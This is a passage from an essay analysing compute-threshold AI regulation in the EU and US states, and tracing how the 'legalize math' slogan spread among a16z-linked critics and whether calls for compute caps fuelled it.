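The EU AI Act comes nearest to combining a compute threshold with case-by-case review. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or market impact match those of models above that threshold. It can consider the model's training data, benchmark results and number of users. DeepSeek's V3 would be a plausible candidate. This power lets the Commission catch dangerous models that the threshold misses, but it also gives officials more discretion, and developers cannot tell in advance from training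 compute alone whether their models qualify. A critic who dislikes arbitrary power should therefore prefer a compute threshold by itself, even though it is a worse guide to danger.

### Whether the thresholds reach small developers

Critics predicted that as prices fell, the thresholds would come to cover small companies. This has begun to happen in Europe, if a well-funded start-up counts as small. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, and the Act has no revenue floor, so a start-up that can raise that sum is covered however little it earns. By Epoch's estimates, the French company Mistral crossed the threshold in 2024, a year after its founding. The maximum fine is at least €15 million, which could exceed the cost of the training run, although any fine has to be proportionate.

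Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A start-up that spends $1 million fine-tuning a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would use about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the 10^25 that would make it responsible as a provider.

The American threshold has not reached small companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. If the price of an operation halved every two years, a run of 10^26 FLOP would still cost about $4.4 million after ten years. Many more developers could afford it by then, but those with less than $500 million in revenue would have only the light duties, including the short report and incident reports.

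The Illinois law is less clear about companies that fine-tune existing models. All three states count the operations from the original training run as well as those from later changes, so a start-up's fine-tuned version of a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model is arguably a frontier model. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. Illinois covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", without clearly requiring that the company performed all the operations. A court would probably read the three laws alike, and the start-up's duties would be light even if it were covered, but the Illinois legislature could have avoided the doubt by copying California's wording.

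The revenue floor does more than the compute threshold to protect small businesses. SB 1047 had used a floor of $100 million in training costs for a model, while the newer laws use the revenue of the company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. This helps ordinary start-ups, but it also helps rich laboratories with no product. A company could raise $5 billion from investors, train a model with 10^27 FLOP and earn no revenue, and it would not have to publish a safety framework in any of the three states. New York's original law would have covered such a company because it counted total spending on compute, but the amendment replaced that test with revenue.

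### Who can change the numbers

Officials repeatedly raised the computer export limits of the 1990s as machines got faster. Only the European threshold can change in a similar way. The Commission may amend it as technology develops, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

The states can change their thresholds only by passing a new law. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. New York's regulator will include recommendations in a yearly report from 2028, and the Illinois agency will do so from 2029. New York's regulator can also add to the duties by requiring additional reports and publications, but it cannot lower the threshold from 10^26.

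Nobody has settled which way the thresholds should move. Heim and Koessler say that better algorithms are a reason to lower them, but that they should rise if testing shows that models above them pose little risk, or if cheaper computing puts too many developers with few resources over them. They add that the right level depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can withstand an attack.

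SB 53 directs California's officials to keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As training runs grow, that would probably mean raising the threshold. A higher threshold would keep small companies out, as the legislature intended, but it would also exempt models as powerful as those the law covers today. The legislature recognised in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require another law.

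## Why the slogan spread and whether calls for caps helped it

Most of the best-known uses of the slogan come from people connected with the investment firm a16z. They first described AI as mathematics to argue that it could not turn against people, and soon used the same description to argue that governments should not regulate it.

### From harmless mathematics to forbidden mathematics

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June 2023, Marc Andreessen described AI as "math – code – computers" that people build, own and control (quoted in AIwire, *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen*, 2023). He thought it was a category error to expect AI to decide to kill everyone, because it had not evolved through a struggle for survival as animals had. Later that month, he told the analyst Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* that anyone could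 learn how AI works from textbooks, and that it involved "lots of matrix multiplication" and linear algebra.

Marc Andreessen's essay "Why AI will save the world" answered people who feared that AI would cause human extinction, and the United States did not yet have a threshold on training compute. But he already had legislation in mind. He wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023).

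Andreessen's point about evolution concerns what a machine could want. It does not show that governments should leave machines alone, since governments regulate cars even though cars have no wish to hurt anyone. In the same year, he also argued against regulation, writing that regulating AI, which he described as "math", was the foundation of a new totalitarianism.

The phrase caught on easily in effective accelerationism (e/acc), a loose online movement that began in 2022 and whose members want technology to advance as fast as possible. Its name is a play on effective altruism, the movement whose donors pay for much of the research on AI's dangers. Fortune (2025) places Andreessen close to the centre of e/acc and credits him with helping to make it mainstream. Accelerationists argue largely through memes, which suit a two-word demand better than an objection to section 4.2 of an executive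 order.

In mid-October 2023 Andreessen published a *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Meyer criticised in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (2023). Andreessen argued that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and he likened deaths that AI could have prevented to murder. Anyone who believes this will object to almost any rule that delays a training run, whether or not it sets a compute threshold. Biden's order, signed two weeks after the manifesto appeared, did not make any mathematics illegal, but Andreessen's profile on X soon read "Techno-optimist. E/acc. Legalize math."

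In 2024 the argument moved to California, where Martin Casado, an a16z partner, helped lead the campaign against SB 1047. The year before, he had recorded a podcast with Andreessen, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), about the June essay. In July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz brought the slogan into the presidential election with their story about officials who threatened to classify mathematics. By September AP was describing the slogan as the critics' usual complaint.

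Prominent new uses are harder to find after that. Horowitz told his version of the White House story in February 2026, but other opponents of regulation had moved on to different arguments. Kahn (2026) reported that in August 2026 David Sacks accused Dario Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. That comparison is about bureaucracy and permission, not mathematics.

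### Jokes, shorthand and literal claims

Sriram Krishnan, an a16z partner who later advised the Trump White House on AI, joked about an illegal floating-point operation. He was playing on a common Windows error message of the 1990s, which told users that a program had "performed an illegal operation" and would be shut down. "Legalize math" is also a joke, and it lets people show which side they are on. Neither joke is meant as a factual claim, but people who saw many like them could easily have come to believe that the government had made it a crime to compute too much.

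Other uses of the slogan exaggerate, but they are shorthand for arguments that a critic could defend at length. When Andreessen wrote in March 2024 that restricting AI means restricting "math, software, and chips", he was expressing the familiar view that the law should govern what people do with AI and leave the technology alone. Horowitz's complaint about "how much math you're allowed to do" reflects a worry that any number in a law will become a limit.

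Some critics could explain their objections without the slogan. In August 2024, Casado told Sriram Krishnan on the podcast episode *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, recorded about a week before that vote, that a developer above the threshold would have to report to a state agency and might be liable for a catastrophe if it had not followed best practices. This is a fair description of a trigger. Casado intensely disliked the bill, but he evidently understood that it did not ban large models.

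Andreessen was speaking literally when he claimed that linear algebra might become a state secret. Fortune (2024) covered the claim under the heading "AI regulation could ban entire fields of higher math", which leaves out how the investors had thought regulation might eventually lead to such a ban. Fortune also wrote that Biden's order "would regulate who could operate supercomputers", when the order only required the owners of large clusters to report them. A reader who knew the order only from this article would reasonably have concluded that the government was choosing who could own a fast computer.

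### The memory of encryption

The slogan has a literal basis, since training consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which compute thresholds measure. But that cannot explain why the slogan spread. Engineers also use a great deal of matrix multiplication to design aircraft and bridges, which governments have regulated for decades, and nobody calls those regulations a ban on mathematics.

People in the software industry had a particular reason to hear it differently, because many of them remembered when the government had actually licensed encryption. Andreessen co-founded Netscape, whose web browser used 128-bit encryption keys in the United States but only 40-bit keys in the export version. Steven Sinofsky, who wrote the Hardcore Software essay in the week of Biden's order, used to run Microsoft's Windows division and had long been a board partner at a16z. He compares the order's list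 of dangerous capabilities to the language once used against encryption, and its thresholds to the old limits on key length. He also mentions the T-shirt printed with forbidden code.

Casado had helped create a course on cybersecurity policy at Stanford. He told Krishnan that the government had tried "size limits on compute" in the late 1990s and that they had been a laughably bad idea.

The older argument over encryption had also supplied phrases. In 2017 Malcolm Turnbull, then Australia's prime minister, defended a plan to give the authorities access to encrypted messages by saying that the laws of mathematics were very commendable, but that the only law that applied in Australia was the law of Australia. Technologists have quoted the remark with delight ever since, and they already had a complaint ready when an American president signed an order that relied on a count of mathematical operations.

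The critics brought up the 1990s themselves, which is good evidence for this explanation, and the explanation doesn't depend on anyone having proposed a cap on training. It also helps explain why much of the criticism mistakenly assumes that the new thresholds require permits. The encryption rules of the 1990s required permits, and people who reasoned from those rules tended to assume the thresholds did too.

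### A number nobody could picture

Biden's order gave no reason for choosing 10^26. When Sinofsky reached the thresholds, his first reaction was "where the heck did this come from?" He said he did not know, but guessed that people who had testified to Congress had proposed numbers that would not interfere with their own plans.

A weakness in Sinofsky's guess is that the general threshold applied only to companies rich enough to reach it, so established companies that lobbied for it would have been lobbying for paperwork that their smaller rivals did not have to do. They might still have wanted it as a first step towards heavier rules that they could afford and start-ups could not. Sinofsky seems to have suspected this, but he gave no evidence that it had happened.

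Hardcore Software also shows how a programmer may misread a legal threshold. Sinofsky imagines early regulators limiting spreadsheets to 255 rows, or numbers to 18 decimal places, and writes that every "hard-coded limit" is a mistake. In a program, such a number usually is a limit, so software with room for 255 rows can't hold a 256th. But a number in a law may only trigger a requirement. Sinofsky read the order's 10^26 threshold as a programmer would, as a cap.

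The number was also hard for listeners to check. Casado called it "this silly flop number" and told Krishnan that the industry had caught up with it within a year and a half, and that even small companies had done so very quickly. He was speaking ten months after the order, when no publicly released model had reached 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 passed that level in February 2025, which roughly fits Casado's year and a half, but its developer, xAI, was one of the best-funded companies in the industry. If he had said that small companies were already spending more than $100 million on the chips for a single training run, many listeners would have doubted him at once.

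Casado had a stronger objection that does not depend on when anyone reached the number. He told Krishnan that someone could spend a million dollars training a dangerous model on classified information, while someone else spent a hundred million on a harmless one. He also thought large general models might be safer than small specialised ones because they average over so much data. This is a serious criticism of compute as a measure of risk, but it is irrelevant to whether compute thresholds ban mathematics.

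### What the investors stood to lose

Casado told Krishnan that he had a "fairly biased view" of the $100 million floor because he worked with several private companies that would soon be doing training runs of that size. He thought a company could reach that level after only a few rounds of investment. SB 1047 would therefore have covered companies in which a16z had, or might want, a financial interest.

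AI regulation was only one of Andreessen Horowitz's complaints about the Biden administration. According to Fortune, the first of Andreessen and Horowitz's three main reasons for backing Trump was a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which Andreessen called the final straw, and the third was the treatment of cryptocurrency companies. Andreessen objected to the AI order partly because of its effect on competition, saying it would create "an OPEC of AI" in which a few large companies controlled the supply.

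In the Stratechery interview, Andreessen had also been relaxed about restricting China's access to advanced chips, which limits arithmetic far more directly and severely than making a company fill in a questionnaire. When Thompson asked whether the restrictions were reasonable, Andreessen doubted that they would work for long, but said that if there was a way to keep China five years behind, "fair enough". He was willing to accept some government limits on computing, at least on a rival state. Patriotism explains this as well as profit does, and he told Thompson that his firm simply followed American foreign policy.

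Financial interest helps explain why a16z campaigned so hard, but not why it chose this slogan. Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047 and had at least as much at stake, yet neither made mathematics its main argument. Even a16z's letter to Senator Wiener led with other objections. The firm's partners mostly used the slogan on podcasts and social media, where audiences would remember it and were unlikely to ask which clause they meant.

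### Which came first

If calls for caps made the slogan believable, they should have come before it.

| Date | Calls for caps or a halt | The slogan and remarks leading to it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The pause letter; Yudkowsky's ceiling on training compute | |
| June 2023 | | Andreessen calls AI math, code and computers |
| Autumn 2023 | Draft treaty for a global compute cap | "Legalize math" |
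| March 2024 | Gladstone's report | "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips" |
| July 2024 | | Linear algebra as a possible state secret |
| Autumn 2024 | *A Narrow Path* | "How much math you're allowed to do" |
| 2025 | *Keep the Future Human*; MIRI's treaty | |
| February 2026 | | Horowitz retells the White House story |

Yudkowsky called for a cap about ten weeks before Andreessen's essay, so the two could be connected. The encryption version of the slogan is much older than either, so calls for caps cannot have created it, though they may have revived it.

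The best evidence that calls for caps helped the slogan spread is Andreessen's June 2023 essay. He complained that people afraid of AI were demanding restrictions that ranged from a ban on developing it to military air strikes on data centres, and he dismissed their position as a conspiracy theory about math and code. The air strikes are almost certainly a reference to Yudkowsky's article in TIME, which also proposed the ceiling. So when Andreessen began calling AI mathematics in public, he was partly answering a man who did want governments to limit how much computation anyone could use for training. His alarm at that proposal was reasonable, even if most people who worried about AI had not endorsed it.

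### What later critics cited

Once the White House issued its order in October 2023, critics mostly attacked the order rather than proposals for caps. Sinofsky blamed "technology doomsayers" for influencing the White House, but he based his argument on the order's text and the history of computing, not on anyone's proposal for a cap. In the July 2024 podcast, Andreessen and Horowitz complained about the order and about what officials had told them.

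Krishnan came closest to making the connection when he described SB 1047, the California bill, as a projection of Yudkowsky's conversations and the long argument between effective altruists and optimists. Neither he nor Casado mentioned a ceiling on compute in that exchange. Krishnan was explaining why some people thought AI was dangerous, and he went on to ask Casado whether models would keep improving. Listeners who remembered the TIME article might well have heard a warning about a compute ceiling anyway.

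One accelerationist, Brian Chau, did argue directly from the advocates' own writing. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, an essay in his newsletter From the New World, reviews the 2024 study of compute governance by Sastry and colleagues. Chau thought a chip registry would lead to something worse, because a state that demands to know everything about an area will "inevitably demand omnipotence over it". He also attacked an idea in the study that the government buy most advanced chips at market prices and hold them in reserve, which he considered effectively nationalisation.

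Chau, however, feared other controls more than a cap. He thought that controls on algorithms would mean arresting people for publishing papers or code, and that a licensing agency would favour established companies, whereas a numerical limit on hardware would treat everyone alike. He concluded that a compute cap was in theory the best "middle ground" between the two camps, although he expected politics to prevent it. By this reasoning, a trigger that created a government registry could be more threatening than a cap that created none. His newsletter shows that an accelerationist could read the advocates' proposals closely and fear the bureaucracy more than the limit, though one newsletter can't represent the whole movement.

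MIRI's proposed treaty, published in November 2025, offers another test of whether calls for caps drove the slogan. It included a cap and came close to banning some mathematics, so if caps had been driving the slogan, the best-known people using it should have cited the treaty. None of them seems to have done so. When Horowitz returned to the subject three months later, he talked about his meeting with Biden's officials. He and the others may have ignored the treaty because no government had adopted it, in which case their silence is weak evidence about whether caps worried them.

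### Advocates who supported both

The critics had a factual basis for suspecting a hidden next step. The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter in 2023 and asked the Commerce Department to widen its reporting rule in 2024, and a director of the institute proposed a cap in 2025. Gladstone's scheme combined a permit threshold with a higher cap. Casado named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as one of the people who had paid for the campaign for AI safety laws. Casado thought these donors sincerely believed in the danger, and that was part of his objection to them.

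A few supporters also described the trigger as a first step. One blogger who welcomed Biden's order wrote that it was partly a move to lay the groundwork for regulating computing power, and that the ultimate goal was to be able to interfere with what AI could do. He did not expect the reporting duty itself to become oppressive, but he thought governments might later need to impose costly safety requirements or even prohibit some training. Opponents who feared that reporting would lead to restrictions could point to a supporter who had recommended that progression.

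Other people wanted thresholds but not caps. Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute only as a first filter, and Wiener's bill, SB 1047, never contained a cap. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, argued against a voluntary moratorium in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. He and two co-authors, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote that it would fail because armies want the capabilities it would halt. Casado had named both Hendrycks and Schmidt as central to the push for regulation, so if he believed that everyone behind the bill was working towards a ban, he was wrong about at least these two.

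A campaigner who supports both a reporting rule and a cap on training can show what some of the rule's supporters hope for, but has no power to turn the rule into a cap. No American official has tried to turn a reporting threshold into a cap, though Biden's later export rule reused the number.

### Opposition to people who wanted no cap

Amodei has repeatedly asked for regulation without asking for a cap on compute, but that did not soften the criticism from Reason or Sacks. When he told the television programme *60 Minutes* that he favoured "responsible and thoughtful regulation", the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) objected that rules would benefit only Anthropic and other rich companies, which could afford to comply while newcomers could not. Sacks's remark about a DMV came the following summer.

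Leading the Future, a political fund that a16z helped to finance, announced in November 2025 that its first target would be Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. His bill did not contain a cap either. In an essay on policymakers, a16z describes its opponents as advocacy groups that use "doomsday scenarios" to shape legislation, funded by philanthropists and by companies that benefit when competition is stifled. The firm calls this an alliance of Baptists and bootleggers, after the preachers who wanted to ban alcohol and the smugglers who profited from the ban. This argument can be used against any rule that established companies can tolerate, whether or not the rule is based on compute.

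These cases suggest that the opposition would have been about as fierce if nobody had ever proposed a cap. They are weaker evidence about the slogan, because most of the critics in them did not use it. Even the evidence about opposition is imperfect, because many accelerationists regard everyone who worries about AI as part of one movement, so Yudkowsky's proposed cap may have influenced their view of Amodei, who had never endorsed it.

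Calls for caps probably had little effect on how the slogan began or who repeated it. Its users had the encryption story, a threshold given as an unexplained number of mathematical operations, and strong reasons to oppose the rules. But the calls strengthened one argument behind the slogan. A critic who said in 2024 that some supporters of reporting rules wanted to limit computation itself was right, and could have named them. Most critics instead made the less well-supported claim that the reporting rules already limited computation.

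### Whether to say it openly

People who want a cap have disagreed about whether to say so. In October 2023, days before Biden's order, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture published *Lying Is Cowardice, Not Strategy*. They accused others in AI safety of privately believing that development should stop while publicly recommending something milder. They argued that this misled politicians and the public about what the experts thought. MIRI adopted a similar policy of bluntness, and its treaty states the cap and the restrictions on research plainly.

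Keeping quiet about caps would have removed very little of the criticism, since critics were calling thresholds a ban on mathematics without citing any caps. The argument for silence is that a reporting rule is worth having and will be easier to pass if nobody associates it with a ban, which would be reasonable if silence worked. Silence would also have been risky, because an opponent who discovered that a campaigner for reporting rules secretly wanted a cap could have accused the campaigner of deceit as well.

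Legislators who want a threshold to serve only as a trigger, not a cap, would do better to say so in the law. A reporting law could state that it gives no official the power to forbid or limit training, much as section 3(c) of Trump's 2026 order disclaims any licensing requirement. The clause would not bind a later legislature, and the Fable affair showed that officials may find the power elsewhere. Still, it would make it harder for critics to claim that this law bans computation, and they would have to argue instead that a future one might.

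### What the public makes of it

No published poll or experiment seems to have tested how people understand the slogan. Pollsters have often asked whether Americans want AI companies to test their products or slow down, but the answers do not show whether anyone believes that a compute threshold bans mathematics. Sacks's post endorsing Andreessen's story got millions of views, but view counts do not show that readers believed the story, or even knew that it had once involved linear algebra.

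A fairly simple experiment could settle part of the question. Researchers could give everyone the same short description of a reporting rule with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, also give half of them a paragraph about campaigners who want a cap, and then ask everyone whether the rule forbids anyone from training a large model. If the people who read about the campaigners said yes much more often, calls for caps would be making triggers look like bans. If both groups made the mistake equally often, the number itself would be a more likely cause. A third group could read the rule with the threshold given as a cost of about $140 million and no mention of operations.
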